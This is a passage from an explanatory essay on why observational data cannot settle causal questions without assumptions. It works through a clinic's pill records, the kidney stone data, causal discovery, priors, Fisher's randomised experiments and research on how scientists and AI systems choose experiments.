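where θ stands for the network's parameters, ℓ is the penalty for one patient, and the sum runs over the four combinations of pill and recovery. The probabilities P(x, y) are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 in all three stories. So L has the same value for every θ, and gradient descent from the same starting point leads to the same network whether or not the pill works. Replacing ℓ with a cleverer penalty doesn't help, and neither does an extra term that discourages large parameters, because these changes affect L equally in all three stories. Whatever answer someone then reads out of the network about do(X=1), it will be the same answer in all three worlds, and so wrong in at least one of them.

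The records still limit what the pill's effect could be. Forty of the 100 patients took the pill and recovered, and they would do so again if everyone had to take it. We don't know how the 50 who didn't take it would have responded. If none of them would have recovered with the pill, 40% of all patients would recover under do(X=1), and if all of them would have, 90% would. By the same reasoning, between 10% and 60% would recover if nobody could take it. The pill might therefore raise the recovery rate by as much as 80 percentage points or lower it by up to 20. Data on more patients of the same kind would not narrow this range.

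A drug can be strongly associated with survival and still lower the survival rate if everyone takes it, as another example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. All of these resistant patients survive if they take the drug, and 70% survive without it. None of the other patients survive if they take it, but 30% survive without it. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. An official who read this difference as the drug's effect and gave it to everyone would find that only 25% survived, whereas 40% would survive if nobody took it. The drug's good results reflected the doctors' sound choice of patients.

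### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are typical. Their theorem concerns structural causal models, which describe a system with one equation for each variable. Each equation gives its variable's value in terms of other variables and unobserved inputs, which follow a probability distribution. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. A complete model of this kind determines the answers to questions at all three levels.

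We usually don't have the complete model, only data that it generated. Bareinboim and colleagues say that, for a given true model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true one at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. If doing collapsed to seeing, anyone with enough observational data could calculate the effects of interventions from any causal model that fit the data. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of models for which any collapse occurs has measure zero. A causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being in this set, just as a random point on a ruler has probability zero of being at exactly 5 centimetres.

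Observational data alone never determine the effects of interventions. The proof shows that for any true model, there is a rival with the same observational data but different effects. If some variables vary together, then in the rival, a hidden common cause, like the severity of the disease in the clinic, entirely explains why. If all the variables are statistically independent, the rival contains an effect that happens not to show up in the observational data.

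A treatment can have an effect that doesn't show up in observational records. Suppose each patient has two hidden fair coins, takes the pill if the coins match, and recovers if the first coin shows heads. The pill would also cure patients whose coins show tails and then heads, but their coins don't match, so they never take it. In the records, half of the patients recover both among those who took the pill and among those who didn't, so the pill looks useless. Giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%.

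The measure-zero exceptions concern the upper step, from experiments to counterfactuals. For example, if X is a coin toss and Y always copies it, observations and experiments together settle every counterfactual question.

Neural networks do not remove this limit, even though a large enough one can approximate any continuous function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) replaces every equation in a causal model with a neural network that receives random numbers between 0 and 1 as its unobserved inputs. The paper proves that for any causal model without loops whose observed variables take finitely many values, some set of these networks matches it at all three levels. It also proves that the hierarchy theorem applies to the networks, so even a perfect fit to the observational data leaves the effects of interventions undetermined. The theorem again allows exceptions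 for a set of true models with measure zero, but there are none for the step from seeing to doing, because each rival model can be represented by some set of networks.

So a network may be able to represent the right causal model without being able to learn it from observational data. Some networks represent the pill causing recovery, others represent recovery leading patients to take the pill, and others represent hidden severity affecting both. All of them fit the clinic's records perfectly. Which one training produces depends on the design of the networks and where gradient descent starts, not on whether the pill works.

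Researchers can sometimes learn about causes from observational data by combining it with assumptions. People sometimes take the theorem to rule this out, but Bareinboim and colleagues reject that reading in a footnote and point out that some of the best-known results in the field were obtained this way.

### What an assumption adds

The usual way to state such assumptions is with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. Each missing arrow rules out a direct effect. An effect is identifiable if all the causal models that fit the data and respect the assumptions agree on it. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) describes one way to check this with neural networks. A program searches the networks that fit the data and respect the assumptions for the largest and smallest possible values of the effect. If the two values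 are equal, the effect is identifiable. For P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) in the clinic, the two values without any assumptions are 0.9 and 0.4. If we assume that recovery doesn't influence pill-taking and that nothing unrecorded influences both, they are both 0.8.

That assumption is often too strong, but it becomes more plausible if someone has recorded the likely confounder. Suppose that Z is the only common cause of X and Y, and that X doesn't affect Z. Then

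P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

where the sum runs over the values z of Z. This is the adjustment formula. It closely resembles the formula for ordinary association:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

Both formulas average the results across the values of z. The ordinary formula weights them by how common each value is among the people who took the treatment, and the adjustment formula weights them by how common it is in the whole population. If an experimenter assigned treatments at random, the two sets of weights would be equal.

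C. R. Charig and colleagues' 1986 comparison of kidney stone treatments has become the standard illustration. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B removed the stone through a small puncture.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

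Treatment B, the puncture, has the better record overall, but treatment A, surgery, has the better record for both small and large stones. This happens because three quarters of the surgery patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with less than a quarter of the puncture patients. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

To adjust for stone size, we need its distribution among all 700 patients. There were 357 small stones (51%) and 343 large ones (49%). The formula then gives

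A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

We would therefore expect about 83% of treatments to succeed if everyone had surgery and about 78% if everyone had the puncture, which reverses the ranking.

A curve-fitting program could do this arithmetic easily, and Pearl says that estimating such quantities is where deep learning excels. But nothing in the table shows that it is the right arithmetic. Suppose the same numbers came from a study whose rows recorded whether patients had normal or high blood pressure a week after treatment. High blood pressure would then be a common effect of surgery and one of the ways it did harm, so adjusting for it would remove that harm from the comparison. If nothing else influenced both the treatment and the outcome, the plain totals would be correct and B would be better, so identical tables would lead to opposite conclusions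 about which treatment to use.

The data can't confirm the assumptions behind the adjustment either. Pearl points out that for a diagram like this one, where all three variables are connected, the assumptions have no testable consequences, so the estimate "must lean entirely on the assumptions encoded in the graph". If surgeons also tended to operate on healthier patients, the figure of 83% would be too high, and no analysis of these three variables would reveal the error.

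For more complicated diagrams, Pearl and others developed a set of rules called the do-calculus. Given a diagram, researchers can use these rules to derive a formula for an interventional probability whenever one exists. If the rules cannot produce a formula, the data are not enough to determine that probability.

### Can an algorithm find the diagram?

So far a person has supplied the diagram. Causal discovery algorithms are designed to infer as much of it as possible from observational data, some by looking for patterns of independence among the variables.

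Suppose a sprinkler runs on a timer, regardless of the weather, and someone records every morning whether it rained, whether the sprinkler ran and whether the lawn is wet. Rain and the sprinkler are independent overall. But they are not independent among mornings when the lawn is wet, because if the sprinkler didn't run, it must have rained. If instead rain affected the lawn and the lawn affected the sprinkler, rain and the sprinkler would vary together overall, but would be independent once we knew the state of the lawn. An algorithm that finds the first pattern in the records can therefore conclude that rain and the sprinkler each affect the lawn.

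But many diagrams imply the same independences, and such an algorithm can't determine which one is correct. These diagrams belong to the same Markov equivalence class. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, X affects Z and Z affects Y. The reversed chain, in which Y affects Z and Z affects X, can produce exactly the same data. If each link copies the previous value with a 10% chance of error, the probability that Y equals 1 after X is set to 1 is 0.82 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the reversed one. With only two variables that vary together, like the pill and recovery, independence tests can't reveal the direction of the effect.

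These algorithms also need assumptions. The simplest ones assume that there are no unrecorded common causes. They also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the diagram says they must be, and not because two influences cancel. The example with two coins breaks this assumption. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) mentions a well-known result that, for any given diagram, violations of faithfulness have measure zero. This is somewhat reassuring, but people build some systems to make influences cancel. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature however cold it is outside, so the records would show no connection between the weather and the room's temperature.

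Stronger assumptions about the form of the equations can reveal more. Ibeling and Icard note that if there are no hidden common causes, every effect is linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve, observational data determine the whole model. For example, suppose X is the roll of one die and Y is the total after rolling a second. Whatever X is, the difference Y − X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, so Y is X plus independent noise. In the other direction, the best straight-line prediction of X from Y is Y/2, and the size of its errors depends on Y. The error is always zero when the total is 2, but can be as large as 2.5 when the total is 7. A linear model with independent noise therefore fits only from X to Y. If bell curves replaced the dice, the errors would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the data would fit either direction equally well.

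Some researchers train neural networks to do causal discovery, using simulated data whose correct diagrams are known. *Learning Identifiable Structures Helps Avoid Bias in DNN-based Supervised Causal Learning* (2025) reports that the limit applies there too, and that when the data can't settle the direction of an arrow, one popular design has a bias that neither a larger model nor more data can remove.

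### Is probability theory enough?

Pearl has often said that the language of statistics can't express causal questions. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue in *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* that he is wrong. They advise writing down the joint probability of everything in all the situations one cares about, including the situation after an intervention.

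Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the example of aspirin. People with worse headaches take more of it and also have longer headaches. In one simulation with their numbers, people who take twice the dose have headaches that last about one and a half times as long, although doubling someone's dose would halve the duration. To calculate the effect of changing the dose, they use two sets of variables. One set describes the severity, dose and duration in the world that produced the data, and the other describes the same quantities in a world where somebody assigns the dose. They assume that severity has the same distribution in both worlds and that duration depends on severity and dose in the same way, but that in the second world the dose no longer depends on severity. The effect can then be calculated with ordinary probability theory, so in this approach the do-operator is a convenient abbreviation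 but not strictly necessary.

This seems right about the notation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues even think the dispute is mainly about the meaning of the word "statistical", which Pearl uses only for the study of the observed distribution. The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with them about the language. In a 2019 review of *The Book of Why*, Pearl's popular book with Dana Mackenzie, he doubted that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. But he also agrees with Pearl that "data analysis alone cannot solve any causal problems" without substantive assumptions.

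The notation doesn't settle the matter, as the clinic's records show. We can write a joint distribution over the observed and the altered clinic for each of the three stories. Probability theory then correctly gives 0.8 for the working pill and 0.5 for each of the others, but the records support all three equally. Mlodozeniec and colleagues concede in an appendix that the effects of interventions are not identifiable from observed data without further assumptions. They see their method's advantage as forcing people to state those assumptions openly. Choosing a different framework doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare three mathematical frameworks and likewise start from the premise that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those of associational analysis.

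Mlodozeniec and colleagues also suggest a different source for the problem in machine learning, the same-distribution assumption, which is common in statistics but not essential to it. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires replacing that assumption with another. If the pill works, then when the clinic makes everyone take it, the recovery rate among those who take it stays at 0.8 and the overall rate changes. If recovery leads people to take the pill, the overall rate stays at 0.5 and the rate among those who take it changes. The distribution can shift under both accounts, but a different part of it stays the same in each, and we can't tell which account is right from observations made before the shift.

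### Would good priors be enough?

Another objection is that the theorem, though true, may not matter much. It covers all possible causal models, and no sensible learner would treat them all as plausible. A learner with good priors, meaning well-chosen beliefs about which models are likely before it sees the data, might do well in the real world.

This is partly right. Bareinboim and colleagues' result holds for any smooth distribution over models, so considering some models likelier than others doesn't avoid it. But a learner can also exclude whole families of models. The linear models with dice-like noise have measure zero among all causal models, yet they still matter, because anyone entitled to assume that the true model is among them can identify it from observation alone. Ibeling and Icard mention a related criticism, that such results depend on how one measures the space of models,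 and they prove a version of the theorem that uses topology instead. Their version also shows that no amount of data could verify any assumption that would generally allow us to infer counterfactuals from experiments.

*Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) treats the assumptions behind identifiability results as priors too, calling them "hard priors" because they exclude some models before anyone looks at the data. On this view, assuming that stone size is the only confounder differs only in degree from believing that it probably is.

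In this case, a prior can't improve with the data as priors normally do. Suppose a learner gives each of the three stories about the clinic a probability of one third. The records are equally likely under each story, so the probabilities are still one third after the learner sees them. The learner's estimate of P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is then the average of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which is 0.6. That is wrong in all three stories. If the learner instead gives 90% to the story in which the pill works and 5% to each of the others, the estimate is 0.77, and records from a million more patients would not change either estimate.

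*FADO* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for a neural network trained on simulated examples to estimate causal effects. The simulations act as the prior. When they contain only linear models with noise that does not follow a bell curve, the estimates approach the true effects as the data grow. With bell-curve noise, the data can't determine which variables cause which, so the estimates approach an average over all the causal models that fit the data, weighted by the prior.

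Some researchers think this is good enough for practical purposes. Bynum and colleagues call a causal effect identifiable if some method of estimation comes within a chosen margin of the truth with a chosen probability, when the true model is drawn at random from the prior. A learner who is 90% sure that the pill works can answer 0.8 every time, so the effect is identifiable with a 10% risk of error. The effect isn't identifiable at that risk for the learner who gives each story a probability of one third. The definition is useful because it can handle small samples and mixtures of observations and experiments, but any guarantee it provides is only as reliable as the prior.

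A more cautious option is to use priors that don't rule out any causal model consistent with the data, as *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) recommends. For the clinic, such a prior would allow any value from 0.4 to 0.9.

People have good priors about many things, and don't need a trial to doubt that wet lawns cause rain. Much of this knowledge presumably comes from acting on the world and seeing what happens, and a language model may pick some of it up from what people have written. So the objection refutes the claim that a system trained on observations can never be right about an intervention. But nobody can tell from the clinic's records whether a learner's prior is good. A learner who starts 90% sure that the pill works will still be 90% sure after reading the records of a million more patients, even if the pill does nothing.

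## What does an experiment do that more data cannot?

The clinic could learn more by giving the pill to ten patients chosen at random than from a million more records. Suppose again that someone considers each of the three stories about the pill equally likely. More records of the old kind would leave the probability that the pill works at 33%. If the clinic gives the pill to ten such patients and eight recover, that probability rises to 77%, because the chance of exactly eight recoveries is 30% if the pill works and about 4% in each of the other stories.

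The data from the ten patients are informative because the clinic decided who would take the pill, so the causal hierarchy theorem's limit on observational data doesn't apply.

### Cutting a variable off from its usual causes

Patients usually have reasons for taking a pill, and those reasons could be related to whether they recover. When a clinic assigns the pill at random, those reasons no longer affect who takes it. In a causal diagram, random assignment removes every arrow that points to the pill and leaves the other arrows in place.

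The philosopher James Woodward set out exact conditions for such a manipulation in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Suppose the clinic draws up a list of patients who will get the pill. The list must determine who takes it, overriding the patients' own reasons. It must affect recovery only through the pill and be unrelated to anything else that affects recovery. A doctor who puts the stronger patients on the list breaks the last condition, even if the patients have no say. The list breaks the second condition if patients recover faster simply because a doctor has given them something, which is why medical trials give the comparison group a dummy pill.

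Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) point out in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that manipulating a variable also hides its usual causes. While the clinic decides who takes the pill, its data can show what the pill affects but not what normally leads people to take it. So the trial can't distinguish the story in which recovery leads people to the pill from the one about hidden severity, since the pill is useless in both. To tell them apart, the clinic would have to cure some randomly chosen patients by other means and count how many then take the pill. The share would be 80% if recovery leads people to the pill and 50% if hidden severity explains the records.

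### Holding other things fixed

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described the method of difference. If something happens in one case but not in another, and the cases otherwise differ in only one respect, then that difference is connected with it as cause or effect. Mill's example is a man shot through the heart. He was full of life a moment earlier and nothing else about him had changed, so we conclude that the shot killed him.

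No two cases differ in only one respect, so experimenters make them alike in the other respects they think matter. Scientists call this control. For example, without air, falling objects would all accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, but air resistance makes their accelerations differ.

De Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, tested a learning algorithm on data from videos of balls dropped from a bridge in Vancouver, about 35 metres up. Experimenters had dropped 11 balls twice each, including a golf ball, basketballs and plastic balls with holes, and the researchers analysed ten of them. The algorithm received the height of each ball 15 times a second. It had to find an equation for the acceleration, using as few terms as possible from a list that included a constant, the height, the velocity, and their squares, cubes and products.

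When the algorithm fitted each ball separately, most of the equations contained a term for height, as if gravity changed noticeably on the way down. The researchers then required every ball's equation to have the same terms, but allowed the coefficients to differ. This left only a constant and a term proportional to velocity, which is a sensible description of gravity and air resistance. But the constants ranged from 6.7 to 9.8, and even two drops of the same volleyball gave 8.1 and 9.6. For the baseball and both basketballs, the equations implied that air pushed the ball downwards. Anyone who took these results at face value would conclude that each ball has its own gravity, which is closer to Aristotle, who thought that heavier things fall faster, than to Galileo.

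Some of this was due to shaky hand-held video and the limits of one algorithm. But de Silva and colleagues also ran simulations with a realistic form of air resistance, which at high speeds grows roughly with the square of the speed. The algorithm never found the squared term, no matter how many measurements they gave it. They suggest isolating such an effect with a different experiment, such as dropping the balls through a denser fluid or using a large, light ball.

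Galileo changed the experiment too, by rolling balls down gentle slopes. A solid ball that rolls two metres down a two-degree slope takes about four seconds and reaches only about one metre per second, whereas the fastest balls from the bridge reached 27 metres per second. If air resistance grows with the square of the speed, it is some 700 times weaker on the slope. The pull of gravity along the ball's path is only about 29 times weaker, so air disturbs the motion far less. The slower motion is also easier to time. Galileo found that the distance grows with the square of the time, so a ball rolls four times as far in twice the time.

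This worked because Galileo already suspected that air interfered with the fall. In Daily Philosophy's *More Aristotle than Galileo?*, Catherine Greene argues that finding a law often depends on knowing which data to leave out, such as observations of falling feathers. She adds that Galileo had a reason to doubt Aristotle before he dropped anything. If a light weight falls more slowly than a heavy one, then tying them together should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair weighs more than either and so should fall faster than both. This contradiction is a reason to compare objects that differ in weight and little else. De Silva and colleagues similarly argue that researchers can't control a factor until they have some idea that it matters, so early experiments on a new subject are often badly controlled. They regard the bridge drops as that kind of experiment.

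### Letting chance decide

The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed assigning treatments at random to deal with factors that nobody has thought of. A coin toss has no connection with how ill a patient is, how rich the soil is, or any other factor that might affect the result, including those the experimenter has never heard of.

Fisher's best-known illustration, from *The Design of Experiments* (1935), concerns a woman who said she could tell by taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and presents them in random order. She knows that there are four of each and has to pick out the four with milk first. The number of ways to choose four cups from eight is

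(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70

Only one of the 70 possible choices of four cups is entirely right, so someone with no ability has a 1 in 70 chance of a perfect score, or 1.4%. Getting three of the four right would be much weaker evidence. There are 16 ways to pick three right cups and one wrong one, so the chance of doing at least that well by luck is 17 in 70, or 24%. With only six cups, three of each kind, the chance of a perfect score by luck would be 1 in 20.

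These figures are correct because the order is random. Eight cups of tea always differ in strength, temperature and the thickness of the china. If the experimenter poured all the milk-first cups before the others, they would be cooler by the time the taster drank them, and she could succeed by choosing the coolest. With a random order, a taster who can't tell which cups had the milk poured first has a 1 in 70 chance of identifying them all, whether she picks the coolest cups, every second one, or follows any other habit. The calculation requires no assumptions about the tea or about how people guess.

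Even so, about one in 70 tasters with no ability would get a perfect score. For this reason, Fisher insisted that no single experiment can establish a natural phenomenon. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) applies his point to AI systems that analyse data, which can now produce plausible results very quickly. It warns that "more analysis is not a substitute for discriminating experiments" and recommends treating such results as hypotheses until someone has tried to refute them.

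Randomisation makes the groups in a trial alike only on average. Suppose the pill is useless and half of 100 patients have the mild form of the disease. If the clinic splits the patients at random into two groups of 50, the treated group will usually have between 20 and 30 mild cases. With 30 mild cases in one group and 20 in the other, we would expect recovery rates of 56% and 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points that has nothing to do with the pill. With 10,000 patients, an equally unlucky split would produce a difference of only about 1 point.

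So more data help once the clinic has randomised, but in the original records hidden severity would produce the same 60-point gap however many patients the clinic added.

### Changing several factors at once

Mill's method suggests changing one thing at a time, and schools often teach this as the rule for a fair test. Fisher thought it was a poor rule. Suppose a farmer in a dry region wants to know whether fertiliser and irrigation increase the harvest, and the true yields, in tonnes per field, are as follows.

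| | No irrigation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser | 2 | 2 |
| Fertiliser | 2 | 4 |

Suppose fertiliser and irrigation together double a field's harvest, but neither has any effect alone. A farmer who tests each separately on an untreated field will wrongly conclude that both are useless. Statisticians call such a combined effect an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Fertiliser adds 2 tonnes with irrigation and nothing without it, so the interaction is 2 − 0 = 2 tonnes.

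A factorial design includes every combination of the factors, so the experimenter can measure the interaction between them. It also makes better use of the fields. With twelve fields, changing one factor at a time would mean leaving four untreated, fertilising four and irrigating four, so each comparison would use only eight. In a factorial design with three fields for each combination, the average effects of fertiliser and irrigation each come from comparing six fields with six, so both estimates use all twelve.

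An experimenter can create combinations of conditions that existing records may lack. If farmers who can afford irrigation always buy fertiliser too, the records contain no irrigated field without fertiliser, and nobody can learn from them what irrigation does alone. An experimenter can create such a field. But the number of combinations doubles with each two-level factor, reaching 1,024 with ten factors, so experimenters often test a carefully chosen fraction of them and give up detecting some of the more complicated interactions.

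### How many experiments does it take?

Setting several variables at once can also greatly reduce the number of experiments needed to find what causes what. Eberhardt and colleagues consider N variables whose causal diagram is completely unknown. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are always enough when N is greater than 2, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently of each other, the number drops to log₂ N, rounded down, plus 1. For 10 variables that means 4 experiments instead of 9, and for 1,000 variables, 10 instead of 999.

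An example with 10 variables shows why. Each variable gets a different label of four binary digits, such as 0110, and none gets 1111. The first experiment randomises the variables whose labels have 1 as their first digit and leaves the rest free. The other three experiments do the same with the second, third and fourth digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for any two variables A and B, some experiment randomises one of them, say A, and leaves B free. If they still vary together whatever other variables one takes into account, A directly affects B. If they don't, either B affects A or there is no direct link between them. Because A's label is not 1111, another experiment leaves A free, and it settles which is true, whether it randomises B or leaves B free too.

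These figures depend on the strong assumptions that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the sample. They also assume that the experimenter knows exactly which variables are independent in each experiment, which in practice would take a great deal of data. But prior knowledge can reduce the number of experiments needed. Someone who already knows that wet lawns don't cause rain, for example, doesn't need to test it.

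The clinic's problem breaks the first assumption, because one of the three stories involves a hidden common cause. For such cases, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N experiments on single variables are enough for N variables. Here that means one experiment on the pill and one on recovery, which together distinguish the three stories. If the pill and recovery vary together in the records but neither experiment shows an effect, something else must be influencing both.

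### Finding the few variables that matter

All of this assumes a list of variables, which a scientist studying something new doesn't have. John Wentworth argues in *Science in a High-Dimensional World* that the main purpose of experimental control is to produce that list. He imagines early scientists who want to know what determines a sled's speed on a slope. It could be the angle, the weight, the weather, a curse, the phase of the moon or the footsteps of foxes in the woods. There are billions of candidates, far too many to test one by one.

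So the scientists standardise whatever they can. They use the same sled with the same weights, on the same smooth board at the same angle, and eventually, after controlling about a dozen things, they get the same speed every time. This is useful even though no real hill is like that board, because the moon and the foxes kept changing throughout while the speed stayed the same. The scientists can therefore dismiss billions of variables without examining any of them.

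Wentworth puts this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another. If the controlled variables X completely determine the speed Y, then for any other variable Z

I(Y; Z | X) = 0

which means that once we know X, learning Z tells us nothing more about Y. The argument also works approximately. If the scientists can always predict the speed to within 1%, everything else in the universe can affect only that last 1%. Other variables may still matter indirectly. Rain can slow a sled by wetting the slope, but it makes no further difference once the scientists have fixed how wet the slope is.

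The argument covers only variables that changed during the experiments. If every laboratory is at normal air pressure, the scientists have controlled air pressure without knowing it. Wentworth relies on replication to catch such accidents, since a different team in a different place will unintentionally vary some of what the first team held constant. He adds that if no team ever varies something, it probably stays constant outside the laboratory too, so the results will still work for most purposes, though they might fail for a sled in space.

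The scientists in the sled experiment set the angle and the weights themselves, which largely avoids the problem of being able to predict the speed without knowing what causes it.

Wentworth thinks that finding out why results vary is usually more valuable in the long run than testing whether one factor has an effect. He compares a biologist who tests whether a certain compound makes yeast grow faster with one who investigates why seemingly identical yeast cultures grow at different rates, and who eventually traces most of the difference to the age of the first cell. A reader reviewing the essay objects that most medical research tests whether one treatment helps with one condition, and that this is useful even though many other factors affect the condition. The objection seems right, because randomisation lets the clinic measure the average effect of its pill without knowing what else influences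 recovery, though it may then have little idea whether the pill would work equally well on different patients.

### Phenomena that no record contains

The experiments so far involved events that also happen without experimenters, such as recoveries and falling balls. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that experimenters often create phenomena that did not exist before. His main example is the Hall effect. In 1879 Edwin Hall passed an electric current through a strip of gold leaf between the poles of a magnet and found a small voltage at right angles to the current. Hacking claimed that the effect does not exist in a pure state outside such apparatus, because the right arrangement doesn't occur in nature free of other influences.

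Before 1879, no program could have found Hall's voltage in existing records, however good it was at finding patterns, because no table of measurements contained it. What Hall discovered about currents in such an arrangement may have been true all along, but that makes little difference to someone who learns from records. A theory might have predicted the voltage, but James Clerk Maxwell had suggested in the leading textbook that a magnet would not affect the current itself, and Hall was partly prompted by doubts about that passage.

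### Which experiment should come next?

Scientists can do only a tiny fraction of all possible experiments, so they need some way to choose. One approach is to pick the experiment that best separates the theories under consideration, and statisticians can calculate which one that is. Suppose someone gives even odds that the clinic's pill works. If the clinic treats one more patient, the chance of recovery is 0.8 if the pill works and 0.5 if it doesn't, or 0.65 overall. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

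H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measured in bits. The expected information gain is the uncertainty about the outcome now, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which theory was true:

H(0.65) − ½[H(0.8) + H(0.5)] = 0.934 − 0.861 = 0.073 bits

Settling the question completely would take 1 bit, so this is a small step.

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that chooses psychology experiments in this way. In one series of experiments, people saw two sequences of coin flips and said which looked more random. The system selected, from all possible pairs, those for which the answers would best distinguish between the current theories of how people judge randomness.

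Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, tested whether choosing experiments according to theory is a good idea. They noted that philosophers had defended the familiar strategies only with verbal arguments, and compared them in computer simulations. Each simulated world had 20 or 100 measurable properties, and its observations formed between 2 and 30 clusters. Groups of 5 or 10 simulated scientists explored each world. In each experiment, a scientist set one property to a chosen value and recorded others. A scientist's theory was a small neural network trained to compress each observation into 3 or 6 numbers and reconstruct it from them.

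The groups differed in how they chose experiments. In the "confirmation" group, scientists looked near an earlier observation that their theory explained well, and in the "falsification" group they looked near one it explained badly. In the "disagreement" group, they looked where two theories' predictions differed most, which is roughly what philosophers call a crucial experiment. Other groups sought observations as unlike the earlier ones as possible, or chose at random. After 300 observations per group, Dubova and colleagues measured how well the theories reconstructed both the data the scientists had collected and 10,000 fresh samples from the whole world.

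Across 9,060 simulations, random choice produced the most accurate theories of the world and confirmation the least accurate. Falsification and disagreement came in between, both clearly worse than random choice. When the researchers judged the theories only by the data the scientists had collected, the ranking was nearly the opposite, with confirmation at the top and random choice near the bottom. Scientists who followed their theories had gathered a narrow set of observations that were easy to explain, so they had no sign that anything was wrong. The order did not change when the researchers started each scientist with up to 100 random observations.

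Something similar seems to have happened among real researchers, as a reader recalls in a comment on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. They disagreed about whether people play games as the theory of Nash equilibrium predicts, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Each side kept getting results that supported its view because it chose the kind of game that suited that view. This led to the idea of testing the theory on randomly selected games.

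The simulations are weaker evidence about science in general. Their "theories" are fitted by gradient descent and judged by their average error over the whole simulated world, so the study mainly shows how to collect data for a curve fitter, which needs a broad sample. Galileo wanted a simple law, and experiments with a few rolling balls were more useful to him than a representative sample of falling objects would have been.

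Dubova and colleagues note that they judged every simulated scientist on the whole world, which is unfair to specialists. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) extended the model and judged each scientist only on the region its own community studied. The theories still seemed better than they were. This supports the claim about false confidence, but Louis and Dubova mainly varied how scientists copied each other's theories, so their study isn't a second test of random experiments.

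Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), including Dubova, ran a closer test in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*. They questioned whether the clusters in the original worlds were realistic, and replaced those worlds with four published models of human thinking, such as one of how people choose between gambles. The theories were now logistic regressions, a standard type of formula for predicting choices. In all four cases, choosing conditions at random did better than picking those on which two theories disagreed most. It also did better than falsification in every case except the gambles, where falsification won. The researchers conclude that the best strategy depends on the phenomenon, and that random choice is a good default when nobody knows much about it.

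In both sets of simulations, the available theories could only approximate the truth, which may explain why separating them was of so little use. The clinic's trial works well because one of the three stories is true, so evidence against the others counts in its favour. If all the theories are wrong, an experiment designed to separate them may only reveal which is least wrong under some unusual conditions. Scientists seldom know whether one of their theories is true, which is a good reason to do some experiments of each kind. Prystawski and colleagues did this in a follow-up study of how people interpret ambiguous descriptions, choosing half of the displays for expected information gain and half at random. They cite the simulations and leave the general question to future work. Dubova thinks it is too early to give up carefully designed experiments, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing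 the scientific method* (2026).

Jessica Hullman makes a more basic criticism in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* She finds random sampling appealing but points out that it requires some prior view of what to sample from. The simulated scientists chose from a complete list of properties, which real scientists don't have. A team that chose balls and bridges at random would have collected a much more varied set of drops than the one from Vancouver, but all of them would still have been through air.

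## How far can science go without experiments?

Nobody can randomise planets, repeat an ice age, or assign people to smoke for thirty years. Astronomers, geologists and epidemiologists have still learned a great deal, which counts against the view that experiments separate science from curve fitting. Some people keep that view and regard these fields as less scientific. Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, wrote in 1999 that hypotheses about the remote past "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific".

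### Traces of past events

The philosopher Cleland (2001) quotes Gee and disagrees in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*. Cleland argues that scientists who study the past start with several rival explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. Before 1980, the proposed causes of the dinosaurs' extinction included disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite. Then geologists found large deposits of iridium in the layer of rock from that time. Iridium is rare at the Earth's surface but common in meteorites and deep inside the Earth, so either a meteorite or volcanoes could have left it. But the same layer turned out to contain more shocked quartz, a mineral with crystals deformed by extreme pressure, than any known volcanic process could have made. Researchers still had to show that the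 dinosaurs died out quickly, at about the time of the impact.

Smoking-gun evidence, such as the quartz, supports an explanation for the same reason the trial of the clinic's pill does. The evidence is much more likely under that explanation than under its rivals. Such evidence doesn't have to come from an experiment.

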